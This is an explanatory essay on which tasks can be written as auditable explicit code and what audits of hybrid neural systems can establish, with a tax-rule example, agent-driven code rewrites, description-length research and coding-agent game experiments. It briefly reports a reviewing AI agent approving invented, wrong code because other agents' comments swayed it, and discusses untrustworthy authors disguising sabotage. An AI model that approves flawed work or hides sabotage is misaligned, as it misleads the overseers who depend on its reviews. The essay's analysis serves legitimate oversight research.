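# Tasks that resist explicit code, and how far software with neural parts can be audited

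## What an auditor can do with explicit code, and why neural parts enter it

A computer program is a set of instructions, and for most of the history of computing people wrote all of them. Engineers now also make software from neural networks, which are large arrangements of multiplications and additions. A computer adjusts the numbers in the network, called weights, until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. No one chooses the weights one by one or can tell what the network will do by reading them.

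Explicit code is a program whose rules are written as instructions a person can read, without large tables of fitted numbers. The definition excludes these tables because anyone could paste a million weights into a source file, and a reader would learn nothing from them about how the program behaves. A neural component is a part of a program that gets its behaviour from weights learned from data. A hybrid system is software whose result depends on both explicit code and one or more neural components.

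Picture a tax office that still accepts paper forms. Computing the tax takes five lines in the programming language Python:

```
def tax(income):
    if income <= 11600:
        return 0.10 * income
    else:
        return 1160 + 0.12 * (income - 11600)
```

For a single person in 2024 with taxable income up to $47,150, US federal income tax is 10% of the first $11,600 and 12% of the rest, but the income arrives as ink on paper. A scanner turns the ink into a grid of brightness values. A network multiplies those values by its weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through several layers to produce a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The tax office takes the digit with the highest score. People write a 7 with or without a bar and a 4 with an open or closed top, and hand-made rules for such shapes miss too many cases. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun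 et al., 1998) describes a network-based cheque reader that was already in commercial use and read several million cheques a day.

### Five operations on a tax rule

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can trace a system's results to their causes, predict its behaviour on new inputs, locate its faults, edit it with a known effect, and prove properties of it. An outsider can do all five with the tax rule.

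Suppose a taxpayer with an income of $20,000 gets a bill for $2,168 and asks why. The income is above $11,600, so the last line applied, and the tax is $1,160 plus $1,008, which is 12% of the remaining $8,400. These steps are a complete trace of the bill. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for legal AI, bases its definition of "auditable" on this kind of trace. A reviewer must be able to inspect which legal rule the system applied at each step, to which facts, and with what result. Such a trace is a good start, but it only covers a case that has already happened.

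An auditor can also predict what the code will do in cases that have not yet come up. They can work out by hand that an income of $30,000 will lead to a bill of $3,368, and can describe whole ranges, such as that everyone with an income at or below $11,600 pays a tenth of it. They can also find mistakes by reading the rule before an odd input arrives. For example, if a form shows a loss of $1,000, the rule returns a tax of minus $100, a refund that no legislator intended.

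An auditor can usually trace a fault in explicit code to a particular line. If a programmer typed 1610 instead of 1160, everyone above the threshold would pay exactly $450 too much and everyone else the right amount, a pattern that points to the last line. Faults are easier to find when the code has the same layout as the text it implements. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for statutes in which each paragraph of law has a matching piece of code, so a lawyer and a programmer can review the two side by side. Translating the rules for French family benefits into this language uncovered a bug in the official implementation.

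The same knowledge lets an auditor edit the code. Changing 0.12 to 0.13 raises the tax on $20,000 by $84 and doesn't affect anyone at or below the threshold. But even five lines can be easy to get wrong. Moving the threshold to $12,000 means changing three numbers, and if a programmer forgets to change the 1160, a person with $12,001 will pay about $40 less than a person with $12,000.

A proof can rule out that kind of mistake for every income, whereas a test covers only the incomes someone tried. For example, a proof can show that a higher income never leads to a lower tax. In the original rule, each of the two formulas rises with income, and both give $1,160 at $11,600, so this property holds everywhere. But proving the property doesn't prove that the tax is correct. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), a paper on testing tax software, gives the example of a faulty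 program that applies a flat 12% to all income. This program satisfies the property, yet it turns the $2,168 bill into $2,400. The paper works with such properties because the right answer for a given taxpayer is often hard to establish independently. Testers can instead compare two taxpayers who differ only in that one is blind, and check that the blind one owes less.

An auditor may be unable to perform any of the five operations on long or tangled code. France computed its income tax with 80,000 lines in an in-house language and 6,000 lines of C that manipulated tens of thousands of global variables. According to Merigoux and colleagues, only the few experts who maintained the system could audit it.

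### What changes when a network supplies the input

An auditor can do much less with the handwriting network. They can list every multiplication that led it to read a 4 as a 9, but no single multiplication is the reason. They generally have to run the network to learn what it will do with a new form. No particular line contains the fault, and retraining on more examples of the digit 4 may change how the network handles a 9. Proof requires a specification, meaning a statement of correct behaviour precise enough for a machine to check, and nobody has written one for "this ink is a 4". Specialised methods restore some of these abilities, but they have drawbacks and limits.

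If the network passes its reading to the tax rule and misreads $20,000 as $26,000, the rule computes a tax of $2,888, which is $720 too much. An auditor can still trace the bill through every line of the rule, confirm the arithmetic and prove that the formula is right, but will find no error, because the trace ends at the number 26,000. A clerk could catch the mistake by looking at the paper form, but nobody checks each reading in a system that handles millions of forms, or in a car that has to brake within a second.

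Perception is one reason why people add neural components to software they would rather write out in full. Judgment is another, and tax law often requires it. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit on selling a home if the owner used it as a principal residence for two of the previous five years. The Catala version of that section takes the periods of residence as an input, so somebody has to decide before the code runs whether a flat that the owner occupied on weekdays counts. Merigoux and colleagues confine their language to what they call computational law, such as taxes, benefits and pensions, where the terms are well defined and the law leaves little to interpretation. They regard a general system for classifying real situations as an elusive prospect. A designer who wants to automate the classification as well will probably use a language model, which adds another neural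 component.

### Narrow software and cheap programmers

Because neural networks are much harder to audit than explicit code, some AI safety researchers would like AI to write software rather than be the software. In a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Segerie and Gédéon called one version of this idea "constructability". Language models would write an AI system as plain code and improve it through pull requests, which are proposed edits that reviewers can read before anyone merges them. Training a network, by contrast, repeatedly changes all of its weights, and no person reviews the changes.

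They expect three benefits. First, the system would be transparent. A reader could find the code that sets the system's goal, and could notice if a program meant to catch cobras had started to breed them. Second, the system would be possible to oversee, because language models could review the code and automatic tests could check each module separately. Third, it would be under version control, which programmers already use to record changes, so anyone could look up when and why a given behaviour entered the program.

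That comes to four of the five audit operations. The fifth, proof, is deliberately left out. They argue that legible code should be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs about it, and that a proof about a system in the physical world is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes. They also want many specialised programs instead of one general one. A household robot would have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, so a reviewer would have a small program to read and one job to compare it against.

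Segerie and Gédéon call their own reasoning "armchair", and their best evidence that plain code can go far comes from chess. Between its first and tenth versions, before it used neural networks, the chess engine Stockfish rose from a rating of 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. But chess is about the easiest case for plain code, because the rules are exact and anyone can test a change by letting the engine play more games. Segerie and Gédéon concede that no one has built software that masters Go or the recognition of everyday photographs without deep learning, and they leave open whether plain code or a hybrid ever could.

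Their first systems would be hybrids rather than pure code, with small, shallow networks doing narrow tasks that plain code handles badly. They want as few of these networks as possible. Their prototype, a flower recogniser, is itself an assembly of small networks. So even the most determined advocates of readable AI start, like the tax office, with neural components feeding explicit code.

They were optimistic partly because human programmers are slow, and plain-code approaches to hard tasks might work if capable models put in vastly more effort than people could. They were right about the supply of effort. In May 2026 one engineer and about 64 simultaneous copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig into the language Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The engineer was Bun's creator,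 who now works for Anthropic. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand. The new version passed the whole existing test suite before the merge, and the 19 known regressions have all been fixed. GitHub also used Copilot to move the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, counts 800,000 lines of production Rust and writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

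These cases show that writing code now takes little effort, but not that explicit code can do what networks do. Both projects started from a working program in another language, so the agents could always use the original to determine what the new code should do. No such original exists for reading handwriting. The nearest thing is a trained network, and extracting code from one is itself a research problem.

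Checking code has not become easier at the same rate. Sumner's merge added about a million lines, and although he read many of them, his confidence came mainly from the tests and from other copies of Claude told to find bugs. Maurice Heumann's hobby project shows what can happen without a firm test. He had agents rebuild the source code of a 2009 video game from the finished program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the first month's output was extremely readable but wrong, with some logic invented and some left out. The agent assigned to review it let it through, partly because the other agents' comments justifying their changes swayed it. An automatic byte-by-byte comparison of each rebuilt function with the original rescued the project. Readable code makes the five operations possible, but someone still has to carry them out, against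 a standard that doesn't come from the code's author.

Now that labour is no longer the main constraint, anyone planning such a system has to determine which of its functions can be written as explicit code short enough to audit, and what an audit of the hybrid can establish when neural components perform the rest.

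## Finding what blocks a task from being written as code

Engineers often say that you cannot code a task such as reading handwriting, meaning that nobody knows a readable program of manageable size that does the job as well as a trained network. A program does exist for every task that a network performs, because a computer runs the network, such as the tax office's digit reader, like any other program.

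This weaker claim depends on how hard people have looked for a program, and a new one could refute it. It can also hold for several reasons. Experts may be unable to explain how they do the task, there may be no definition of a right answer, new cases may keep arising that no rule covers, or there may be too many rules to read. A designer needs to know which of these reasons apply, because they call for different remedies and some tasks involve all four.

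### Experts who cannot state their rules

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Anyone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the observation Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers had automated bookkeeping and repetitive clerical work because someone could write down the steps. They had made much less progress on work that needs persuasion and intuition, or on work like cleaning, which needs eyesight and constant small adjustments.

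The roboticist Hans Moravec described a related pattern in 1988, now known as Moravec's paradox: computers could match adults at intelligence tests and checkers but not a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement for a very long time, mostly below awareness. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and consciously enough to describe the steps. On this view, the skills that feel effortless should be the hardest to reverse-engineer. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, and thinks it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. The paradox is probably best treated as a hint about which tasks may be hard to code.

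A simple way to detect tacit knowledge is to ask an expert for written instructions, then test them on new cases with a program that follows them literally. A clerk's instructions for computing the tax would pass. A program is a fairer test than a person because a person can already recognize digits. Given the clerk's instructions for telling a sloppy 4 from a 9, a person might ignore them and judge by eye, which would make the instructions seem to pass.

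A programmer can't get tacit knowledge by interviewing experts, but there are other ways to find rules. A programmer can collect 10,000 labelled digits, guess a rule, count the errors and try again. An AI coding agent can repeat this thousands of times without anyone explaining anything, and its rules don't have to resemble how the clerk thinks. Segerie and Gédéon, who proposed writing AI systems as plain code, cite chess as a hopeful case. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a network that had taught itself the game, and taught them to grandmasters. But the grandmasters learned from example positions, so the knowledge may have gone from one tacit form to another without anyone writing it down as rules.

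### Answers that nobody can define

Sometimes the obstacle is defining the right answer rather than finding a method to compute it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein found no single feature common to all games. Board games, ball games and solitaire have overlapping similarities, like the faces in a family, which he called family resemblance. Friedrich Waismann had pointed out in 1945 that even a definition that fits every case so far may leave the next one undecided, as would happen if a cat suddenly grew to a gigantic size. He called this open texture, and it is common in tax law. The phrase "principal residence", for example, is clear in most cases but doesn't settle whether a flat someone lives in only on weekdays counts.

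In an online argument about hand-written AI, a former robotics developer posed the challenge of writing a function in the programming language Lisp that counts the palm trees in a 4K photograph, given as a grid of red, green and blue values. Such a photograph contains about 25 million numbers. The developer argued that because the input is an enormous array of numbers and the output is a set of probabilities, the function connecting them will inevitably be an enormous array of numbers too, with some complications.

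A large input doesn't by itself make a task hard to code. One line of code can average the brightness of the same 25 million numbers, and a program of modest length can find and decode a QR code in the photograph. That program is possible because the designers of QR codes published exactly which patterns count as one. Palm trees have no such standard, so the programmer must decide whether to count a trunk whose crown is out of the frame, a palm on a billboard, or a phone mast disguised as a palm. A botanist would leave out the sago palm, which is not a true palm, but most hotel guests would include it. Ordinary palms are a bigger problem than these odd cases, because any definition will mention trunks and fronds, and neither is defined in terms of pixel values.

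Another participant replied that fuzziness alone can't make the function unreadable, since mathematics can handle fuzzy quantities. The sceptic has to name the property that does. Perhaps each mechanism inside the function affects too many inputs for anyone to edit it safely, or perhaps the mechanisms have too many dimensions for a person to reason about. Both explanations are plausible, but the discussion didn't establish either one.

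To find out whether a task lacks a specification, a designer can try to write a checker before writing the program. A checker takes an input and a proposed answer and determines whether the answer is right without human help. A checker for sorting a list needs only two lines, one to test that the output is in order and one to test that it contains the same items as the input. For recognizing palm trees in photographs, every checker anyone can think of sends the photograph to a person or another neural network.

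The usual substitute for a definition is a set of labelled examples. If three people agree on the counts in 10,000 photographs, a coding agent can test its programs against those counts, and network training has no better data to use. So the lack of a definition isn't really a reason to prefer networks. It does limit what anyone can prove about either kind of program. Even if a recogniser gets 99% of the test photographs right, an auditor has no statement of correctness to prove about the next photograph.

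Some designers can avoid the undefined concept by changing the task. A car doesn't have to recognise an "obstacle" if it brakes for anything taller than 20 centimetres that its laser scanner detects in its path. That rule is explicit and easy to check, but the car will also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

### A world that keeps supplying exceptions

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe everyday actions in formal logic. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. This was an example of what they called the frame problem, in which the programmer has to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean 100,000 statements. Ordinary programming languages avoid this problem because a variable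 keeps its value by default until an instruction changes it. Logicians later found similarly compact solutions.

McCarthy's qualification problem has been harder to solve. A rowing boat will get you across a river if it has oars and doesn't leak, but only if the oars fit, nobody has chained the boat to the jetty, and an endless list of other conditions is met. McCarthy let the program assume that nothing prevents the trip unless there is evidence to the contrary. This shortens the list, but some part of the system still has to recognise that evidence.

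The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no set of rules would be enough. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people size up a situation against a background of bodily skill, goals and culture, which makes a few features stand out as relevant, rather than searching through lists of exceptions. Rules are useful only after this background has made clear which facts they apply to. If a programmer writes the background down as more rules, those rules need a background of their own. Dreyfus accused AI researchers of treating two hypotheses as axioms: that people can formalise all knowledge, and that the world consists of independent facts, each with its own symbol.

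AI researchers ridiculed Dreyfus, but he was right that their predictions would fail. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, for example, had expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967. In 2007 Dreyfus declared that he had won the argument, and he was right about programs made of readable rules with one symbol for each fact. His case against formal systems in general is weaker, because neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, follow exact rules of arithmetic, and now do much of what he thought such systems could not.

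A team can detect an open world by keeping a maintenance log of every case that forces it to add a rule. If the number of new exceptions per thousand cases falls towards zero, the world is closed enough for this task. If the number is still level after a year, more rules probably won't help much. Sorting mail is close to the first kind of task, while mending a leaky pipe under a 30-year-old sink without flooding the kitchen, another of the robotics developer's examples, is close to the second.

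Designers can often limit the situations a program has to handle. A sorting machine can pass an envelope it can't read to a clerk, and a railway can fence its track. Networks also fail on inputs unlike their training data, and explicit code sometimes handles such inputs better. For example, a network fitted to 10,000 past positions of the planets may fail to predict the path of a new comet, whereas a program based on Newton's laws can calculate it. But nobody has found similarly general laws for what happens in a kitchen. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense down as logical rules, had to collect them one at a time.

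### Whether a powerful program has to be long

Even if experts can explain how they do a task, the definitions exist and the list of exceptions is finite, the program may still be too long for anyone to read. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program found that performs a task to a given accuracy. It is an upper bound on the bits the task needs, because someone may later find a shorter program. No general method can calculate the true minimum, which is called Kolmogorov complexity.

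One argument that the program must be long comes from a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. People sometimes cite it to show that a system that predicts a complicated world has to be about as complicated itself. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Predictors may use unlimited time, memory and data. The theorem is:

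*There is a constant c such that, for every n, any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n has a complexity of its own greater than n − c.*

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor never learns. Each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess after it has read the earlier bits. If the predictor always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111 and so on. The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns the sequence. But a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor inside a small loop that flips each guess. If the loop takes c bits, the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity greater than n, so the predictor's complexity must be greater than n − c. Legg also constructs predictors only slightly longer than n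 bits that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so the limit is nearly exact.

The theorem has little bearing on photographs. It applies to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and the sequence that causes the trouble is deliberately built from the predictor's own code, unlike the streets and palm trees in a photograph. The same paper shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as a million random bits repeated forever.

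Another of its results weakens the comparison even more. A single predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence whose nth bit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. If a computer can simulate the physical processes in front of a camera at a remotely reasonable speed, the camera's output is one of these sequences. After n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next bit. The predictor is short enough to write on a page, but its running time rules it out for natural images, because after only 100 bits it needs around 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess.

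Legg notes that a version of the theorem still holds if complexity includes running time as well as length. But the sequence that defeats the predictor is still built for that purpose. Legg also proves that beyond some n, probably around 1,000, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. An auditor would rarely want such a proof, and the result doesn't rule out proving that a car brakes whenever its scanner reports an object.

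In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show how a longer description can substitute for computing time. They trained networks to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, 64 steps ahead. All the cells change at once, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight bits, one for each possible case, describe the rule completely. Some networks had to predict the final row directly. This required learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide, and at first the networks absorbed more of this structure as their computing budget grew. Other networks wrote out intermediate rows. They did worse on small budgets, but above a certain budget they suddenly did better and their description length dropped sharply, probably because they had found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

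Natural data may have a short program of this kind too. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a simulation of the basic laws of physics might in principle reproduce text and images, but would need so much computation that no physical device could run it. Chess engines also use extra computation to keep the program short, but in amounts that real computers can handle. Stockfish's code could stay short because it searches millions of positions, where a program that computed less would need more stored knowledge. Designers should look for other tasks where search can replace stored knowledge, since the resulting program may be much shorter.

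### How long trained networks are

Counting the bits in a network's weights can greatly overstate the network's length. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagined a sender who transmits the labels of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories to a receiver who already has the photographs. Without any model, the labels take 166,000 bits. Sending the weights of a good network first would take more than 428 million bits, so by this count the network seems to be a very poor summary of the labels.

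They then used prequential coding, which never sends the weights. Both sides start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits a first batch of labels, and both sides train their networks on it in exactly the same way. The next batch then takes fewer bits to send because the network can help predict it, and a label to which the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can produce the same trained network. The whole transmission took 45,300 bits, and the resulting network classified 93.3% of new photographs correctly. For 60,000 handwritten digits, it took 4,100 bits, and the network's accuracy was 99.5%.

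At eight bits a character, 4,100 bits is about 500 characters of text. But the receiver also needs the 60,000 images, the design of the network and the training procedure, which the count leaves out, so the measurement doesn't show that 500 characters of Python could read handwriting. The bits are corrections to the predictions of a half-trained network, and a person would learn nothing from reading them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization? (2026)* has since proved that the extra length that learning adds to such a code puts an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. But this description length is relative to the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce, so it also treats the algorithm as given.

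Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to isolate what the network has learned. They add up the bits needed to encode each label when it first appears in training, then subtract the bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the trained network. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 300 bits during training and 1,000 new ones would take 100 bits afterwards, training has written about 200 bits of useful structure into the weights. With random labels the difference is close to zero, because there is nothing to learn that would help with new cases.

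This measure has a drawback for safety work. Donoway and colleagues show that structure relevant only to rare inputs adds proportionally little to the expected improvement on new cases. For example, recognizing a child in a dinosaur costume hardly changes a self-driving car's average accuracy. A short program may match a network's average accuracy but lack the rules an auditor cares about most, so the accuracy target in any description length should include a separate score for rare, dangerous cases.

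Large language models are much bigger, though smaller than their weight files suggest. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics (2026)* cites an estimate that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight), while a typical file uses 16. By that estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model would store about 32 gigabytes. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale (2025)* finds that the information a model gains in training grows more slowly than its number of parameters. Prequential coding should therefore give a tighter limit than parameter counting for models above roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters.

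In requential coding, a newer method, a student network trains on text that a teacher network generates, and the code's length depends only on how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. *Requential Coding (2026)* reports far smaller sizes than earlier methods, and the advantage grows with the size of the model. The method may still overstate the length, because the code includes things that the student learned early and later forgot. It can measure a model's size but isn't yet practical for sending a model, because the encoding can take exponentially long.

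How much learnable structure is there in human text? Finzi and colleagues call the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data its epiplexity. They estimate it from the way a model's error falls during training, and for a very large computing budget they give the formula

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

where D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data, and β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly more data reduces the error. For language they use β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. A trillion tokens then contain about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. With their constants for images of 32 by 32 pixels, a trillion tokens of image data contain only about 0.6 gigabytes. In a smaller experiment, more than 99% of the information in a set of small images was random detail, such as the exact value of each pixel.

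These numbers are rough. The formula relies on prequential coding, which typically gives results several times larger than requential coding. The 11 gigabytes also include everything useful for predicting web text, from grammar to football results, and most applications need only a fraction of that. Predicting pixels is also a different task from recognising objects. Still, the comparison is mildly encouraging for attempts to write perception as code and discouraging for attempts to write out all of language.

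### What an auditor could do with 100 million lines

Segerie and Gédéon estimated the size from human learning. Someone who learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, without stopping to sleep, learns about 10 million concepts. At 10 lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of Apple's macOS. At 40 characters a line, the code would take up 4 gigabytes. This is within a factor of three of the 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text, but both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

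The 10 lines are the weak point. In one of their examples, safety warnings and the name of a construction company suggest that someone has posted signs, and posted signs suggest a temporary fence. Ten lines are enough for that rule if the program already has the symbols "safety warning" and "sign", but far too few to find a sign among 25 million pixel values. Their own flower recogniser uses small networks for that step. If each visual concept needs a thousand fitted numbers, the result is no longer explicit code, however many lines it has.

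If the estimate of 100 million lines is right, the code would be 187 times as long as the Bun program that Claude translated, and would cost about $31 million at the same cost per line. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 500,000 hours, or about 300 working years, to read it. A large company could afford that for something as important as a general household robot. So people could read all 100 million lines, provided that many of them share the work and nobody has to understand the whole.

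Reading every line would not let an auditor perform all five operations, though. Tracing would work well, because the program could record which rules it applied to a given photograph, and named rules would help the auditor locate a fault. Prediction and editing would be harder, because ten million concepts form 50 trillion pairs, and an auditor who changes the rule for "fence" has to know which other rules depend on it. No one could check every pair, so the program's structure would have to guarantee that most pairs never interact. Proof would be possible only for parts that have a specification. France's 80,000 lines of income tax code were already too tangled for anyone but their maintainers to follow, and this program would be 1,250 times as long.

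The author may also be untrustworthy. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write malicious code that looked innocent, and the entries suggest that a capable author can disguise sabotage as an ordinary mistake. To rule out sabotage, a reviewer would have to rule out all bugs. Strict style rules can make this easier. The C coding standard at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory forbids functions from calling themselves and requires almost every loop to have a limit that a checking tool can confirm. A tool can enforce such rules on 100 million lines as easily as on 100, but the rules cover only how the program runs, not whether something it treats as a fence is really a fence.

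A designer can spot a code-size problem early by plotting accuracy against lines of code. Size is probably the obstacle if each extra percentage point of accuracy takes twice as many lines as the last. It isn't the obstacle if accuracy keeps rising while the code stays about the same length, as happened with Stockfish.

### What cheap coding labour changes

The obstacles affect perception, language and judgment to different degrees.

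| Obstacle | Perception | Language | Open-world judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Severe: people see without knowing how | Severe for everyday speech, though grammar books capture some of it | Moderate: experts give reasons, but these don't fully determine the decision |
| No specification | Moderate: people agree about most images but can't define the categories in pixels | Severe for meaning, slight for fixed forms and commands | Severe: careful people disagree, and the rules leave key terms open |
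| Open world | Slight on a standard form, severe on a street | Severe: people keep inventing words and uses | Severe: unforeseen cases are the whole task |
| Size | Unknown, with some evidence that it is smaller than for language | Probably very large for general text | Unknown, and larger still if the task also requires language |

Cheap coding labour helps most when the obstacle is tacit knowledge. An agent that can test thousands of candidate rules against labelled examples doesn't need an expert to explain them. If good rules exist and are short enough, this obstacle may largely disappear.

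When the obstacle is the program's size, agents remove the work of writing it but leave most of the work of checking it, since a reviewing agent may believe the author's comments, as happened with the 2009 video game. Agents could also make the program even larger, because an agent rewarded for every extra point of accuracy has no reason to stop adding special cases. It therefore makes sense to set a limit on length before the agents start.

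Labour can't supply a missing specification. An agent could usefully produce 1,000 borderline examples of palm trees and ask people to judge them, but somebody still has to decide what the hotel or the botanist wants. Where new kinds of cases keep appearing, agents can fix a failure within minutes after it is reported. That is good enough for a photo album, but not for a car, because the first case of a new kind may kill someone.

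The best candidates for explicit code are tasks where tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, such as reading digits from boxes on a standard form. People nearly always agree on the digit, there are only ten possibilities, and the tax office controls the form. Counting palm trees in holiday photographs is harder to write as code, and deciding whether a flat someone uses on weekdays is their principal residence is harder still, no matter how many agents work on it.

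## Testing whether a perception or control task can be coded

The most direct way to test whether a task can be coded is to have a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs by itself) attempt it. A working program shows that the task can be coded, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't be unless the agent had a fair chance.

For a fair test, the designer has to decide what counts as explicit code, give the agent a way to learn from its mistakes, and choose a trained network and a trivial method to compare with the agent's program. Once the agent has written the program, the designer has to run it on data unlike the agent's examples and check that a person can still read it.

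### Deciding what counts as code

An agent that only has to raise a score may write a program that is really a fitted model. This happened in one experiment in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read the source code of games and simulators and wrote programs to control the characters and robots in them. For the combat game StarCraft, it wrote rules, including one that makes a soldier called a Stalker retreat when the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after the Stalker has attacked. For a simulated running robot, where it had only 10 recorded runs to work from, it instead used kernel ridge regression, which chooses an action by comparing the current situation with recorded ones. This method normally keeps a fitted coefficient for every recorded moment, and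 the 10 runs contained 10,000 moments.

A computer runs both programs as ordinary code, but only the Stalker rule is explicit code. A reader can see that raising 2.8 to 4 would make the Stalker retreat earlier, whereas nobody could describe the effect of changing one of 10,000 coefficients. A sensible rule is to allow a fitted number if it has a name and a reader can predict what changing it would do. This allows a small decision tree, which is equivalent to a few nested if-statements, but not a forest that takes the majority answer of 500 large trees. A call to an image-recognition service that contains a neural network is a neural component, even though it is only one line of code.

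A designer can also restrict the programming language. The benchmark in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) requires every controller for a game character to use the same small language, so researchers can compare a coding agent with an exhaustive search through the possible programs. A failure is more informative in such a language because the search can show that no program up to a certain length performs the task.

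### Giving the agent a way to learn from its mistakes

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, asked Codex for a program that plays Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. The first result was mediocre, and the low score didn't show whether the agent had misunderstood the controls, the screen or the game. Weng then told the agent to try out the controls, write code that locates the ball and the paddle, play complete games, log every result, look at recordings of its failures and edit the program. The agent also had to simplify the program and confirm that the score hadn't dropped. Weng calls this heuristic learning because it improves written rules rather than the weights of a network.

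An early version of the program scored 387 and then stopped scoring, although it never lost the ball. The agent worked out from the recording that the ball was repeating a path that hit no bricks. It added a rule that aims slightly off target after 1,024 steps without a point, and the score rose to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839. Finally, the agent changed the program to stop aiming off target when the ball gets close to the paddle, and the score reached 864, the maximum. These versions read the ball's position from the console's 128 bytes of memory. The agent later replaced that part with code that finds the ball on the screen by its colour, and the program scored 864 again.

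The same method worked for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The agent started with a rule that swings the legs in a regular rhythm, which scored about 2,290. Steering corrections and a better rhythm raised this to 3,162. When searching for better constants stopped helping, the agent changed the design. The program now tries dozens of small variations of the next few movements in a physics simulator at every step and uses the best one. It averaged about 6,000 over five runs, in the range of networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). As with Stockfish, search takes the place of stored knowledge. However, the program needs an accurate simulation of its own body, and the simulation available to a real robot on a wet floor would be much less accurate.

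Breakout and Ant could be lucky picks, so Weng also ran the agent on 57 Atari games without human help, three times for each of two kinds of input, for a total of 342 runs. It was not allowed to train a network or read the games' source code. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the median for programs that used the screen was 0.32 after about a million game steps, well ahead of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. After 9.7 million steps it was 0.81, below the roughly 0.88 and 0.92 that two versions of PPO reached after 10 million. PPO was far ahead on some games, such as Video Pinball and Road Runner. The comparison also leaves out the considerable amount of computing the agent used. Weng used GPT-5.4, so a newer model might well do better.

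The designer should record what the agent was allowed to see. The agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues could read each game's source code, and in games they could also play, their programs beat networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. The agent needed 1,789 steps of play to reach 80% success in a maze with a locked door, while DreamerV3, a strong learning method, needed 400,000. But source code exactly describes the game's world, much as the published standard describes QR codes, and no such description exists for a kitchen.

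One failed run is also weak evidence that a task can't be coded. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote programs for 170 tasks in 34 video games from screenshots alone, and could test them in at most eight one-minute games. The best program from a run got 47.8% of the way through its task on average. Taking the best of four independent runs raised this to 65.2%. Four agents that reviewed each other's work, with the same total budget, reached only 59.8%. It makes sense to try several agents that can't see each other's ideas before giving up on a task.

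### Comparing the program with a network and with something trivial

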